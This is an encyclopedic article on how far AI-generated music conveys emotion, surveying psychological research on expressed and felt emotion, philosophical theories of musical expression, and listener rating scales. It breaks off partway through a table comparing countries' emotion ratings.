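# Emotional expressiveness of AI-generated music

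## What it means for music to express, evoke or match a feeling

The emotional expressiveness of AI-generated music is the extent to which it conveys feeling to listeners. Most of this music now comes from text-to-music models, which turn a written description into audio. Psychologists have run experiments on emotion in music since the 1930s, and research on AI music borrows most of their terms and methods. People can mean several different things when they call a piece of music "emotional".

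Suppose a woman has just resigned from an exhausting job. She is relieved, but she also regrets leaving a team that depended on her. That evening she asks a music generator for a slow piano piece that fits her mood. She might hear relief and regret in it, much as people hear gloom in a funeral march without being gloomy. The emotion a listener hears in music, whether or not she feels it, is called expressed emotion. She might also come to feel some of that emotion while listening, which is called felt emotion. The piece might also suit the mood she was in when she asked for it. Choosing or making music to fit or change what a particular listener currently feels is called state matching. Months later she might still be playing the piece, because she felt understood by it or because it reminds her of that evening. This lasting personal significance is called resonance.

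The emotion listeners hear in music often differs from the emotion they feel. *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music* (Schubert, 2013) reviews four possibilities described by the psychologist Alf Gabrielsson: listeners may feel what the music expresses, feel the opposite, feel different things on different occasions, or have no emotion to report for one of the two. Schubert gathered 19 studies from 2003 to 2012 that had asked listeners about both expressed and felt emotion. Felt emotion was rated higher in only 45 of the 178 pairs of average ratings he could compare. People usually hear more happiness or sadness in a piece than they feel, though the gap was smaller for music that listeners had picked themselves. The pairs come from a handful of experiments, mostly with classical music, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

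Expressed and felt emotion can also differ in kind. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion* (2013), listeners heard more tragedy in sad music than they felt, and they felt more romantic and more cheerful than the music sounded to them. Much depends on how researchers word the question. Vernon Lee, who ran what Schubert regards as the first English-language survey on the subject, asked music lovers whether music changed their mood, intensified the mood they were in, or merely let them recognise moods in it. Most of them didn't notice that the last question was the main one. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)* (2024) cites a count in which three quarters of the relevant studies asked for ratings of expressed emotion, so there is much less data on what music makes people feel.

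State matching also depends on the listener's situation. In *The CODA Model*, Lennie and Eerola (2022) imagine a woman who plays the same song, alone at home, on different evenings. It relaxes her when she wants to unwind, excites her when she is expecting a date, and comforts her when the date cancels. The audio is the same each time, and what she hears it as expressing could be the same too. Lennie and Eerola also cite a finding that mood regulation accounts for over half of people's motives for listening. Music can therefore suit a listener's state without expressing the same feeling. The woman who resigned may want company in her regret, or she may want her relief to outweigh it. These wishes probably call for different music, so a generator that rendered "relief with some regret" perfectly could still give her the wrong piece.

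Resonance is the least studied of the four. In *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, He and Sun (2026) say its components include personal meaning, links to one's own life, the sense of being understood, empathy with whoever made the music, and attachment that grows through repeated listening. They reviewed 18 listener studies, published between 2019 and July 2026, on music that AI made or that experimenters attributed to AI. Most measured immediate reactions, recognition of an emotion, or judgements such as liking and quality, and most used short excerpts. Such tests cannot detect attachment that takes months to form. Music can also resonate without doing the other three well, and doing them well doesn't guarantee resonance. For example, a clumsy track that was playing on an important evening may stay with someone for years.

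### Valence, arousal and finer shades

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its position on a plane with two axes. The horizontal axis is usually valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and the vertical axis is arousal, or how activated or calm it is. Happiness is pleasant and activated, so it lies at the upper right. Anger and fear are unpleasant and activated, so both lie at the upper left. Sadness is unpleasant and low in arousal, so it lies at the lower left, while calm and tenderness lie at the lower right.

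The plane is convenient because two numbers are easy to collect and compute with, but it is coarse. It places anger and fear close together, although an angry person may advance on the thing that a frightened person runs from. It represents mixed feelings even less well. Relief is pleasant and regret unpleasant, so a single valence score for the woman in the example would probably fall near the middle and look like indifference. Lennie and Eerola list mixed emotions among the standing objections to a single valence axis. James Russell, whose theory they are discussing, answers that a person can make several evaluations of one thing at once. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring pleasant and unpleasant feelings on separate scales, since, as Schubert points out, a person can feel happy and sad at the same time.

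Emotion categories are broad, named classes that most listeners can tell apart, such as happy, sad, angry and calm. A fine-grained feeling is a state that someone can tell apart from similar states in the same category, as with tender regret and plain sadness. Fine-grained feelings also include mixed states and states that change as the music goes on.

Regret poses a further difficulty because people regret something in particular, just as they feel relief that something is over. Putkinen (2025) notes that the emotions music induces are typically detached from immediate real-life events. A wordless piano piece can perhaps convey that tension has eased and some heaviness remains, but it has no obvious way to convey that the heaviness concerns a team and a resignation. Lyrics, a title, or the listener's knowledge of why she asked for the piece could do that.

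### How sound carries emotion

A listener who hears sadness in a piece is responding to features of the sound. The ones that researchers have studied most are these:

- tempo, the speed of the music
- mode, the choice of scale, which in Western music is usually major or minor
- loudness
- timbre, the tone colour that distinguishes a flute from a trumpet on the same note
- articulation, meaning whether notes run into one another (legato) or stop short (staccato)
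- timing, the small delays and accelerations that a player adds to the written rhythm

None of these cues reliably signals one emotion; fast music, for example, can be joyful or frightening. Juslin (2000), in *Cue Utilization in Communication of Emotion in Music Performance*, uses a "lens model" adapted from the psychologist Egon Brunswik to describe how performers still communicate emotion. A performer conveys anger through several cues at once, each an imperfect sign of it, and listeners infer the emotion by combining the cues they pick up. Juslin asked three professional guitarists to play three short melodies so that they conveyed anger, sadness, happiness or fear. He measured five cues in each of the 72 performances and had 30 listeners rate the playing. The guitarists conveyed the intended emotions, and two players could do so equally well while using the cues differently.

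The model comes with an equation for how well communication works. Achievement, *a*, is the correlation between the emotion the performer intended and the emotion listeners report:

*a* = *G* · *P* · *L* + *C* · √(1 − *P*²) · √(1 − *L*²)

Here *P* is how consistently the performer uses the measured cues, *L* is how consistently listeners use them, and *G* is how far the two sides use the same code. The second term covers whatever the measured cues leave out, and *C* is the correlation between the performer's and listeners' residuals. Suppose performer and listeners share a code completely (*G* = 1), each applies it with a consistency of 0.8, and nothing else links them (*C* = 0). Achievement is then only 0.64, even though nobody has misunderstood the code. The equation can also be applied to a music generator. Communication can fail because the generator's cues mean something else to listeners,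 because it applies the right cues inconsistently, or because listeners interpret them inconsistently.

In *Emotional expression in music*, Eerola, Friberg and Bresin (2013) synthesised 200 versions of four short pieces, varying six cues independently. Forty-six listeners, most with long musical experience, rated how happy, sad, peaceful and scary each version sounded. For each cue, the table gives the setting that raised each rating and the share of the variation in ratings that the cue alone accounted for.

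| Cue | Happy | Sad | Peaceful | Scary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | major, 48% | minor, 54% | major, 5% | minor, 8% |
| Tempo | fast, 12% | slow, 21% | slow, 15% | fast, 1% |
| Register (pitch height) | high, 9% | low, 1% | high, 6% | low, 15% |
| Loudness | no effect | quiet, 1% | quiet, 14% | loud, 8% |
| Articulation | staccato, 2% | legato, 4% | legato, 1% | no effect |
| Timbre | no effect | dark, 1% | dark, 13% | bright, 2% |

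The effects of the cues added up, so a faster tempo raised the happiness rating by about the same amount regardless of the other cues. The cues and the choice of piece, which mattered most for scary music, together explained 77 to 89% of the variation in ratings. That is very high for psychology, partly because the ratings were averaged over all the listeners and the four pieces were among the least ambiguous examples of their emotions that the researchers could find.

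It is less clear whether the same cues can carry finer distinctions. Juslin points out that overlap between cues makes communication robust, because a listener who misses one cue can rely on another, but it also limits how much the music can convey, since many of the cues repeat the same information. Tender regret and plain sadness would probably both come out slow, quiet and legato. In *The effect of tempi and mode on the rating of the perceived emotion...*, Færøvik and Specht (2026) collected 1,280 people's ratings of five simple compositions, each in four tempi and two modes. Mode had a large effect on how uneasy the music sounded, and both tempo and mode clearly changed how vital it sounded. On a third scale, which combined tenderness and nostalgia with wonder, transcendence and peacefulness, tempo and mode each accounted for only about 1% of the variation. Tender music may depend on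 other cues, such as harmony or timing, or a scale covering five feelings at once may have blurred any effects.

Some researchers doubt that music carries specific emotions. In *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* (2018), Céspedes-Guevara and Eerola argue that the sound conveys something more general than anger or sadness, and that listeners attribute the particular emotion to it. If they are right, a prompt, a title or a remark about the music could be much of the reason a listener hears it as "regretful" rather than just "low and unpleasant".

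### How music produces feeling

Hearing regret in a piece of music does not explain how a listener comes to feel it. In *Emotions, Mechanisms, and Individual Differences in Music Listening* (2022), Juslin, Sakka and colleagues describe eight ways music can evoke feelings, and they treat appraisal as an additional way that applies to emotions in general. Five of these matter most here.

**Contagion** occurs when a listener inwardly mimics musical expression that resembles a voice. A slow, quiet, low cello line with a lot of vibrato may make someone sad in roughly the way a sad speaker would.

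Music can evoke emotion by meeting or thwarting listeners' expectations about what comes next, which they form mostly without noticing. An avant-garde piece with no clear key, for example, can make people anxious. *Effects of Unexpected Chords and of Performer's Expression on Brain Responses* (2008) describes an earlier experiment in which unexpected chords raised the electrical conductance of listeners' skin. This is some evidence that expectation affects emotion, but skin conductance is a sign of arousal and does not identify the emotion.

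Music can evoke feelings by association with past experiences. A song can make listeners nostalgic by reminding them of the weeks when they met a partner. A tune often played at parties can cheer people up even if they don't consciously recall any party.

In **rhythmic entrainment**, a bodily rhythm such as the heartbeat drifts towards the rhythm of the music, as when techno in a nightclub excites a dancer. The evidence for this is thin. In the title of a 2024 paper, Juslin and colleagues ask whether heart-rate entrainment is "a plausible hypothesis in need of evidence".

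In **appraisal**, the listener judges an event by what it means for her goals. Music from next door at midnight annoys her because she wants to sleep.

Theorists disagree about the importance of appraisal. Juslin regards it as rare in music, and Lennie and Eerola quote his figure of 2% of musical emotions. They think he defines appraisal too narrowly, and part of their case is the story of Jane, whose feelings about the same song changed when her goals did. If goals matter as much as Lennie and Eerola believe, a system that matches music to a listener's state needs information about what she wants as well as how she feels.

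Juslin, Sakka and colleagues also tested how much the routes explain. They played 72 pieces from 12 genres to 44 people, who rated what they felt and answered questions about each route, such as whether the music had evoked a memory. These answers predicted felt emotion better than the music's acoustic features did. The comparison somewhat favours the routes, because the same person reported both the answers and the feelings in one sitting, and people have limited insight into why they feel something. Firmer support comes from laboratory experiments that Juslin describes in Emotion Researcher's *Music and Emotion*, in which his group produced nostalgia through memories, sadness through contagion and anxiety through thwarted expectations. In some of the group's experiments, the piece that made people sad was faster than the piece that made them happy, which is the opposite of what the table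 of cues suggests.

Two people can so feel different things when they hear the same recording, either because it arouses emotion through different mechanisms or because the same mechanism brings up different memories. Juslin, Sakka and colleagues cite a study that tried to predict felt emotion from acoustic features and brain recordings together, and explained less than 5% of the variation. That study differed too much from the one by Eerola and colleagues for a direct comparison, but the wide gap between their results suggests that sound determines much more of the emotion people perceive in music than of the emotion they feel.

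### What the user of a generator controls

Users control a text-to-music model mainly through the wording of the prompt, which can name a genre, instruments, a tempo, a mood or an occasion. Some systems also accept a melody or a style as a starting point, and researchers have tried prompts that give positions on emotional dimensions instead of keywords. Any input that steers the output in this way is called conditioning. Users can also reject a result and try again, and He and Sun note that people who write songs with AI frequently select, modify and rearrange what a model gives them. All of these choices change the sound, and through it they affect contagion, expectation and rhythm. Memory is harder to influence because a new piece has no history with its listener, though it may resemble music that does. The woman who resigned can type "regret" and describe the job and the team, but she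 has no memories of listening to the piece yet.

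## Whether expressive music needs a maker who feels

The woman who resigned may hear relief and regret in her generated piano piece and still feel cheated, because nobody felt either emotion while making it. The songwriter Nick Cave made this complaint in *Issue #218* of his newsletter (2023), after a reader sent him lyrics that ChatGPT had written in his style. Songs come out of suffering, he wrote, and as far as he knew, algorithms don't feel. He allowed that ChatGPT might one day produce a song that seemed indistinguishable from an original, but he thought it would still be a replication. A student in *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), a study of novice music producers, said that people connect the Fifth Symphony with Beethoven's experience and ideas, and could not see how to connect a piece with an AI model in that way.

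The complaint amounts to a short argument:

1. Music is expressive only if it expresses an emotion that someone has.
2. A music generator has no emotions to express.
3. So the music it generates is not expressive.

The argument's first premise requires someone's emotion, but its second excludes only the generator's. The conclusion therefore follows only if nobody else involved in making the piece supplies an emotion.

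Many philosophers would reject the first premise anyway. They distinguish expressing an emotion, which requires someone who has it, from being expressive of an emotion, which requires only its outward signs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytic Perspectives in the Philosophy of Music* gives the examples of an actor, who can look desperate on stage without despairing, and a Saint Bernard, whose drooping face looks sad even when the dog is happy. Psychologists who ask people to rate expressed emotion are asking what the music is expressive of, and few ask whether anyone was expressing an emotion.

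### Music as the transmission of feeling

The most demanding version of the first premise is the expression theory. In its strict form, a piece is sad only if its composer was sad while composing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Western Philosophy of Music* illustrates this with a 1797 story in which a composer writes a masterpiece of passion music while still violently shaken.

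The novelist Leo Tolstoy thought that art works by infection, with the artist passing a feeling on to the audience, and that better art is more infectious. He held that infectiousness depends on how individual the feeling is, how clearly the artist transmits it, and how sincere the artist is, meaning how strongly the artist feels it. According to EBSCO's summary, he thought that people with no feeling to convey make fake art by imitating admired artists, copying popular fashions or following formulas they learned at school. Critics of AI music often describe generators in much the same way.

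The strict theory is hard to reconcile with how composers ordinarily work. Stephen Davies (2006), in *The Expression of Emotion in Music*, points out that a composition can take months or years, and its composer probably goes through every kind of mood in that time. Composers who were delighted to receive a commission have still written sad requiems. A songwriter's feelings may also leave little audible trace. On Apple Music's *Wild God* page, Cave said that he couldn't tell from listening to most of his records what had been going on in his life at the time, although his last three gave very clear impressions of it.

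The objection I find in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Music* (2007) is more damaging, and it concerns composers who fail.

A grieving but clumsy composer could write a piece that comes out jaunty. The composer's grief therefore cannot be what makes a piece sad, so its sadness must depend on something in the notes.

Jenefer Robinson (2007), in *Expression and Expressiveness in Art*, accepts that music can be expressive without being anyone's expression, but argues that artists can achieve expression as well. For Robinson, an expression comes from someone who has or has had the emotion, and it lets other people perceive that emotion. A work is more expressive the better it shows an audience what the emotion is like. A painter who loves cabbages might paint nothing else and still show viewers nothing interesting about them. The paintings would express the painter's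 love but would hardly be expressive. "Jingle Bells" is cheerful but not very expressive, whereas the end of Beethoven's *Egmont* conveys a particular, triumphant joy. Robinson thinks the richest works of artistic expression combine a real emotion with great expressiveness.

Robinson also quotes the philosopher R. G. Collingwood's description of a man who at first knows only that something is stirring in him, and who escapes from this state by expressing himself. This helps with the objection about long composition, because if composers find out what they feel by composing, the feeling need not be fully formed when they start.

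Robinson's account of expressiveness relies heavily on music's power to make listeners feel the emotion it expresses, but listeners often hear an emotion without feeling it. Robinson can reply that listeners may imagine the feeling instead of having it, and that evoking an emotion is only one way to reveal what it is like.

The distinction separates two complaints about AI music. Some of the novice producers called AI output mechanical, stiff or formulaic. They were describing low expressiveness, which a better generator might fix. The student's question about Beethoven concerns expression, so improving the sound would not resolve it.

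### Sadness without a sad person

Davies thinks music can be sad without anyone feeling sad. People call a willow or a basset hound's face sad without supposing that the tree or the dog feels sad. He argues that this use of the word is literal, though secondary, like the "mouth" of a river. Sad music moves as sad people do, slowly and as if weighed down, and its dense harmonies and unresolved tension resemble their gloom and self-absorption. Peter Kivy independently proposed a similar theory, which gives more weight to the likeness between a melody and an emotional voice. He also used convention to explain why minor chords sound sad to Western listeners, though they don't resemble anything sad people do.

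It is unclear how specific a feeling such resemblances can convey. Davies says that a listener who calls a piece sad doesn't really disagree with one who hears grief in it, and he thinks this high level of agreement may be a reason to believe that music expresses only broad emotions. But he allows that long, complex passages may express states that need an object, such as hope or pride. If regret is one of these states, short clips may be unlikely to express it.

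Jerrold Levinson objects that everything resembles everything else in some way. A funeral march has something in common with joy, and a cup of coffee has something in common with sadness, so Davies's theory must explain why only some resemblances count. Davies answers that the relevant resemblances are those competent listeners experience when they hear the music. This makes expressiveness depend partly on listeners, but it doesn't require a maker with feelings.

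Another objection is harder to answer for generated music. If music merely presents the appearance of sadness, why should anyone value it more than a drooping tree? Davies replies that composers create these appearances deliberately, so listeners can reasonably ask whether they can learn something about the emotion from the music. A willow looks sad by accident and calls for little response. A generated track falls somewhere between the two. It can be sad under the resemblance theory, but Davies's explanation of why the sadness is worth attending to works only if somebody shaped it.

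Levinson's own theory gives the listener's imagination a larger role. On the definition Robinson quotes, a passage is expressive of an emotion if and only if a listener experienced in the genre readily hears it, in context, as an expression of that emotion. Expression requires someone who expresses, so the listener imagines such a person, whom Levinson calls the music's persona. The persona is fictional, so an AI-generated lament can have one if listeners readily hear a mourner in it.

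Davies objects that many sensitive listeners are not aware of imagining anyone, though Levinson can reply that the imagining happens in the background. Davies also doubts that music is precise enough to guide the imagination. An outburst of anger can have much the same dynamics as an outburst of joy, and one listener may hear a single person whose moods change while another hears several people. If so, music could hardly lead listeners to imagine someone whose relief is mixed with regret. A defender could answer that the style, the title and the listener's experience of the genre narrow the possibilities.

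Robinson would restrict personas to Romantic and later music, where the composer invites listeners to hear a persona or works in light of earlier composers who did. She thinks Bach would have found the idea very strange. It is hard to say how this restriction applies to a generator imitating Schumann, since the style has the right history but no composer is inviting listeners to hear a persona.

The philosopher Susanne Langer regarded a work of art as a symbol whose structure can mirror the life of feeling, which ordinary language cannot capture, according to *The Semblance of Self* (1980), a critique of her theory. The Marginalian (2017) quotes her description of music as an "unconsummated symbol", by which she meant that it has a symbol's structure but no fixed meaning. On this view, a passage that builds tension, pauses and then releases it could have the same form as relief, whether or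 not its maker ever felt relieved.

The usual objection to Langer is that symbols can be about an emotion without being expressive of it. The sentence "I am sad" is about sadness but isn't expressive in the way a sad face is. Langer's defenders can reply that music, unlike the sentence, has something of sadness's shape. That reply brings her view close to the resemblance theory and raises the same problem of deciding which likenesses count.

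### Two test cases

Imagine a composer who writes a lament during a cheerful week. Then imagine a man who improvises at the piano after his mother's funeral and records it. By coincidence, a program later produces an audio file identical to his recording. The theories give these answers:

| Theory | Is the cheerful composer's lament expressive? | Is the program's file expressive? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict expression theory | No | No |
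| Tolstoy | Only if the composer has known the feeling | No |
| Robinson | Yes, if it shows listeners what grief is like | Yes, as much as the man's recording, but it doesn't express his grief |
| Resemblance | Yes | Yes |
| Persona | Yes | Yes, if listeners still readily hear someone in it |
| Langer | Yes | Yes |

Laments don't stop being sad when their composers turn out to have been happy, which is a serious problem for the strict theory. A defender could weaken the first premise to require only that the composer has felt the emotion at some time, because the composer might use a memory of grief to judge when a phrase is right. This version still excludes generators, but it also excludes a young composer who has never lost anyone and writes a convincing lament from studying other laments. If memory matters because it guides the choice of notes, a program that arrives at the same notes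 gives listeners everything audible that the memory contributed.

The identical recordings test that last point. Formalists, who think a work's most important properties are those a listener can hear without knowing its history, will say that the two files are equally expressive. Contextualists tie a work to the circumstances of its creation, so they can say that the same sounds make two different works, much as a parrot that says "sorry" isn't apologising, even if it sounds exactly like a person who is.

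It may also matter that the man was improvising. Alessandro Bertinetto, in *Habits of Unexpectedness*, contrasts the view that an improvisation transparently reflects the player's feelings with the view that its expressiveness depends only on musical practice. If the first view is right, the man's recording is evidence of his grief, much as tears would be. A listener who pitied the player and then learned that she had been hearing the program's file would have good reason to stop pitying him, but no similar reason to decide that the music had never sounded sad.

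The persona theory could support either answer, because Levinson's definition includes the words "in context". If the context includes the music's origin, a listener who knows that a program made it may find it harder to hear a mourner in it. Experimenters have found that beliefs about the maker can change people's responses, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because a formalist can call the change a bias while a contextualist can call it a sensible reaction to a different work.

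### Whose feeling could it be?

Suppose generators feel nothing, as the second premise requires. Yuxi Cao argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) that any apparent purpose in their output comes from training data, system design and human feedback. People produce all three, and some of those people have feelings.

One possible source of the feeling is the musicians whose recordings were used to train the generator. Some of them were probably grieving when they recorded, and a generator could not produce convincing laments without such recordings. But a new track doesn't reveal any particular musician's grief. The cheerful composer also learned to write laments from people who had mourned. If learning from people who felt grief satisfies the first premise, it does so for generators as well as composers, and the argument no longer excludes AI music.

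The woman who typed the prompt is a better candidate, since she feels relief and regret. Davies compares expressing sadness in music to carving a sad mask that matches one's own mood. The mask would look sad even if the carver were happy, but it can also express the carver's own sadness. People can also express their feelings with things they didn't make. Someone might show a friend a picture of a Saint Bernard's sad face to explain how her day went, and the picture then refers to her own state. In the same way, a grieving person could pick one track from a thousand and send it to a friend.

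A person who chooses a track is its user but perhaps not its author. Cao argues that writing many prompts and making the final selection are not enough for authorship, because the person may still be working mostly within possibilities the system provided. In Cao's view, an author's reasons must be able to develop during the work and must affect what happens next. The author must also reflect on those reasons and be able to reject the system's default direction. Cao considers these conditions important but not sufficient.

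Suppose the woman's first result is mournful throughout. It sounds wrong to her, and she realises that she is more relieved than she had thought. She asks for a lighter ending, rejects several versions that turn triumphant, and keeps one in which the left-hand part stays heavy. She has found out what she feels by working on the piece, which is close to what Collingwood described. There is a good case for calling the piece an expression of her emotion in Robinson's sense. That case would be much weaker if she had typed "sad piano" and kept the first result.

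Cave later softened his view after seeing a case of this kind. In *Issue #332* (Cave, 2025), he describes a film that a friend made with AI for his song "Tupelo". He found the film soulful and moving, and the friend called AI "a tool, like any other". The example supports the idea that a person can express something through AI, but it provides little evidence about music generators, because the AI supplied images for a song Cave had already written.

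If the piece expresses the regret of the woman who prompted it, it is like an entry in her diary. It doesn't give her the company of someone else who has felt regret, which may be part of what she wants when she wants to feel understood.

### What experiments could settle

If the strict expression theory is true, no listening test can show that a generator working alone makes expressive music. Even if every listener heard tender regret in a piece, it would not count as expressive. Nor can a listening test show that a generator meets Tolstoy's requirement that art begin with the artist's feeling. But researchers could test his claim that sincerity makes art more infectious by comparing how much feeling listeners catch from sincere performers and from generators. Generators could do well enough to refute that claim without meeting his requirement.

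In the abstract of a talk at the Collège de France, the philosopher Pierre Saint-Germier argues that the most influential theories of musical expressiveness imply that AI-generated music is genuinely expressive. He treats how closely it approaches human recordings as a difficult empirical question.

But the theories call for different experiments. For Davies, it matters whether experienced listeners hear the emotion in the sound, so recognition tests are a reasonable start. For Levinson, researchers would also need to ask whether the music sounds like someone expressing that emotion, and whether it still does when listeners know its origin. Robinson's standard is harder to meet, because a listener who correctly picks "sad" from a list may have heard the equivalent of "Jingle Bells". Researchers would need to test whether she got any sense of what this particular sadness is like. Langer's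 theory is the hardest to test, because it requires a way to compare the form of a piece with the form of a feeling.

Whether a piece expresses its user's emotion is also a factual question. Answering it requires evidence of how the piece came about, including what the user felt, which versions she rejected and why. Playing the piece to listeners won't answer it.

Saint-Germier also suggests that people may have exaggerated how much expressiveness in itself adds to music's value, compared with how a composer or performer uses it in a project. If he is right, listeners could still have a reason to prefer a song that someone struggled to write, even if generated music did well in all of these experiments.

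## What rating studies show about categories and finer feelings

People who rate music in experiments usually have to answer with words or scales that a researcher has chosen. If the form offers only "happy", "sad", "angry" and "calm", a listener who clearly hears tender regret can't report it. The evidence on finer feelings therefore depends on how researchers divide up musical emotion, and each of the main schemes leaves something out.

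### Categories and two-number descriptions

Many studies use a few emotion categories from basic emotions theory, which covers emotions tied to survival, such as happiness, sadness, fear and anger. Researchers often add others that seem to suit music, such as tenderness. Some tests of AI music use the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of eight basic emotions.

Listeners agree fairly well on a few broad categories. *Color, Music, and Emotion*, a study of how people match music to colours, reports that people from different cultures tend to give similar answers when they choose among options such as joy, anger, sadness and peace. With more categories, the results are less clear-cut and depend more on whether listeners know the music. Broad categories also hide disagreement, because a listener who hears grief and one who hears wistfulness will both choose "sad". Having fewer options also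 makes a correct guess more likely, since random guessing succeeds half the time with two categories and one time in nine with nine.

Basic emotions also suit everyday life better than they suit music. *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)*, which describes a database of music excerpts rated by listeners, points out that music can sound angry but very rarely makes anyone angry.

Rating valence and arousal avoids forcing a choice between categories. *How Familiarity, Musical Affinity, and ADHD Shape Adolescents' Perception of Musical Emotions* (2025) makes the usual argument that musical emotions are better treated as spectrums because they are often too complex for separate categories. "Sad" music, for instance, can feel good. But these two ratings blur the difference between gentle feelings such as tenderness and nostalgia, which are both fairly pleasant and low in arousal, as well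 as between anger and fear.

In this invented example, valence and arousal each run from −3 to +3, and the table gives the positions of three feelings. Listeners rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each of two slow piano pieces makes them feel each of the three. Each piece's valence and arousal are the averages of the three positions, weighted by those ratings.

| Feeling | Valence | Arousal | Rating of piece A | Rating of piece B |
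|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgia | 0 | −1 | 40 | 10 |
| Tenderness | +2 | −1 | 10 | 25 |
| Sadness | −2 | −1 | 10 | 25 |

Piece B's valence is (10 × 0 + 25 × 2 − 25 × 2) / 60 = 0, the same as piece A's, and both have an arousal of −1. But piece A mostly makes people nostalgic, while piece B makes them tender and sad together, which is closer to the regret of the woman who resigned. Someone who had only the two numbers could not tell which piece to give her.

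### The nine feelings of the Geneva scale

Zentner, Grandjean and Scherer (2008), in *Emotions evoked by the sound of music*, tried to build a vocabulary from the feelings people report when they listen to music. They began with 515 emotion words and dropped those that people rarely used about music, which left a few dozen. At a music festival, 801 people used the remaining words to rate live performances of classical, jazz, pop, rock and world music. Factor analysis, which groups words whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, produced nine feelings. A further study of 238 people found the same nine.

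The result is the Geneva Emotional Music Scale, or GEMS. Its full version has 45 words. The nine feelings fall into three larger groups:

- sublimity: wonder, transcendence, tenderness, nostalgia and peacefulness
- vitality: joyful activation and power
- unease: tension and sadness

GEMS is most detailed for gentle, mostly pleasant feelings, where valence and arousal are least helpful. It is much less detailed for unpleasant ones. A listener can rate tenderness and nostalgia separately, but she would have to rate regret, grief and loneliness all as sadness unless she also rated other feelings. She could record tender regret only as a combination, perhaps sadness with tenderness and some nostalgia. Relief has no category of its own either.

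Researchers disagree about how well the scale works. Zentner and colleagues found that it accounted for felt emotion better than basic emotions or dimensions did, but they designed the scale, so their result should be treated with some caution. Færøvik and Specht cite later work that describes the nine-item short version as less efficient than those alternatives, with some items among the strongest in the comparison and others among the weakest.

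*EMMA* tested whether GEMS omits anything important. In the study, 567 people rated what they felt during excerpts from a set of 364 classical, pop and hip-hop pieces, and could add words of their own. At least six people added each of 25 words. *EMMA* treats eight of these, such as "sleepy", as not naming emotions, and nine others as having synonyms already in GEMS. Because only eight words remained, including "curious", "confident" and "surprised", it concludes that GEMS does not miss any highly significant terms.

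This check could not reveal much about fine-grained feelings. The team relied on thesauruses, so they counted "angry" as covered by words such as "irritated". They also ignored any word that fewer than six people had added, and people are likely to give the same subtle feeling different names. Other researchers have extended the scale. *The effect of context and audio-visual modality on emotions* used a version with 12 classes of feeling, which added boredom, aesthetic feelings such as harmony, and feelings of interest and discovery.

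### Thirteen or more kinds of experience

*What music makes us feel* (Cowen, Fang and colleagues, 2020) used far more music. In the study, 1,591 people in the United States and 1,258 in China made 375,230 judgements of 2,168 samples. According to Scientific American's *Is a Sad Song Sad for Everyone?*, the Western samples lasted five seconds each, and listeners chose from 28 descriptions such as "triumphant/heroic" and "dreamy". Listeners also judged broader qualities, including valence and arousal.

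The statistical analysis found 13 kinds of experience that both groups shared, including joy, calm, dreaminess, triumph, sadness, anxiety and a feeling of being pumped up. The 13 separate defiance from triumph but have no separate category for tenderness or nostalgia, so they are not simply a finer version of the nine GEMS feelings. The number depends partly on which words the researchers offered, so music could well evoke more than 13.

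The American and Chinese listeners agreed with each other more on specific feelings, such as triumph, than on valence and arousal. One would expect the reverse if people first sensed how pleasant and activated they felt and then inferred a specific emotion from that. Cowen and colleagues also found that the feelings blend into one another continuously, so a piece can be partway between calm and dreamy. A fine-grained feeling might then be a position between two named ones.

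It is less clear that listeners felt these emotions. *EMMA* criticises the study for not explicitly separating what listeners felt from what they heard in the music, and notes that one of the study's categories, "beautiful", describes music better than it describes a feeling. The five-second samples add to this doubt, because people can recognise an emotion in music, such as triumph in a brass fanfare, long before they feel it.

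Shared media may also partly explain the agreement between the two countries. William Forde Thompson, a psychologist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that American and Chinese listeners have had considerable exposure to the same Western media and its emotional vocabulary. Samuel Mehr, then head of the Music Lab at Harvard University, thought the study identified the emotions in its music better than any other he had seen, but said nobody knew how far the findings would extend to other music and cultures.

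### Mixed and changing feelings

Listeners can report mixed feelings only if they can give more than one answer. In *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, an online survey, people could pick several of the nine GEMS feelings to describe how sad music usually makes them feel. They picked nostalgia most often, ahead of sadness, so a rating of sadness alone would have missed the most common response.

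Someone who reports both happiness and sadness after a piece may have felt them one after the other. In *It's a Bittersweet Symphony* (2011), Jeff Larsen and Bradley Stastny addressed this by having people report both emotions from moment to moment as the music played. Music with conflicting cues, such as a fast tempo in a minor key, made people feel happy and sad at the same time. This is good evidence that mixed feelings are real, but happiness and sadness are broad categories, and the result does not show that music can produce a particular blend such as relief with regret.

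Some feelings also depend on the order of events. A passage that goes from tense to peaceful may convey relief, while the same material in reverse would probably sound like growing worry. If listeners rate the average tension and peacefulness of each version, the two could get identical scores.

Continuous ratings preserve the order of a listener's feelings. In *Music induces universal emotion-related psychophysiological responses* (Egermann, Fernando and colleagues, 2015), 40 Mebenzélé Pygmies in the Congolese rainforest and 40 Canadians continuously rated valence and arousal during 19 excerpts lasting 29 to 99 seconds each. These ratings show when a feeling changed, but they provide only two numbers for each moment. Rating nine feelings continuously would be far more work for the listener, which probably explains why studies tend to capture either the detail of a feeling or its timing.

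### How far countries agree

A finer vocabulary is useful for communication only if different people apply it to the same music. The largest study of this question is *Cultural invariance in music-evoked emotions* by Yurdum, Simson and colleagues (2026), which Mehr and Disa Sauter, one of Cowen's co-authors, helped to lead. It analysed ratings from 124,394 people in 189 countries who played an online game between April 2019 and August 2026.

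Players heard 15-second excerpts from 276 popular songs in the American Billboard charts of 1951 to 2019. They also heard 118 unfamiliar songs from 86 mostly small-scale societies, whose members sang them to accompany dancing, soothe infants, heal the sick or express love. After each excerpt, players rated from 1 to 4 how much the song had made them feel each of three feelings, picked at random from the 25-word version of GEMS.

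Because each player rated only three of the 25 words per song, most of the possible ratings were missing. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, which is called imputation, and reduced the 25 words to two underlying dimensions that closely matched valence and arousal. For pairs of countries with enough participants, they then calculated how strongly the two countries' average scores correlated across songs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the averages rose and fell exactly in step. They repeated the calculation for the nine GEMS feelings without imputation.

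| Median correlation between two countries | Popular music | Unfamiliar music |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.70 | 0.93 |
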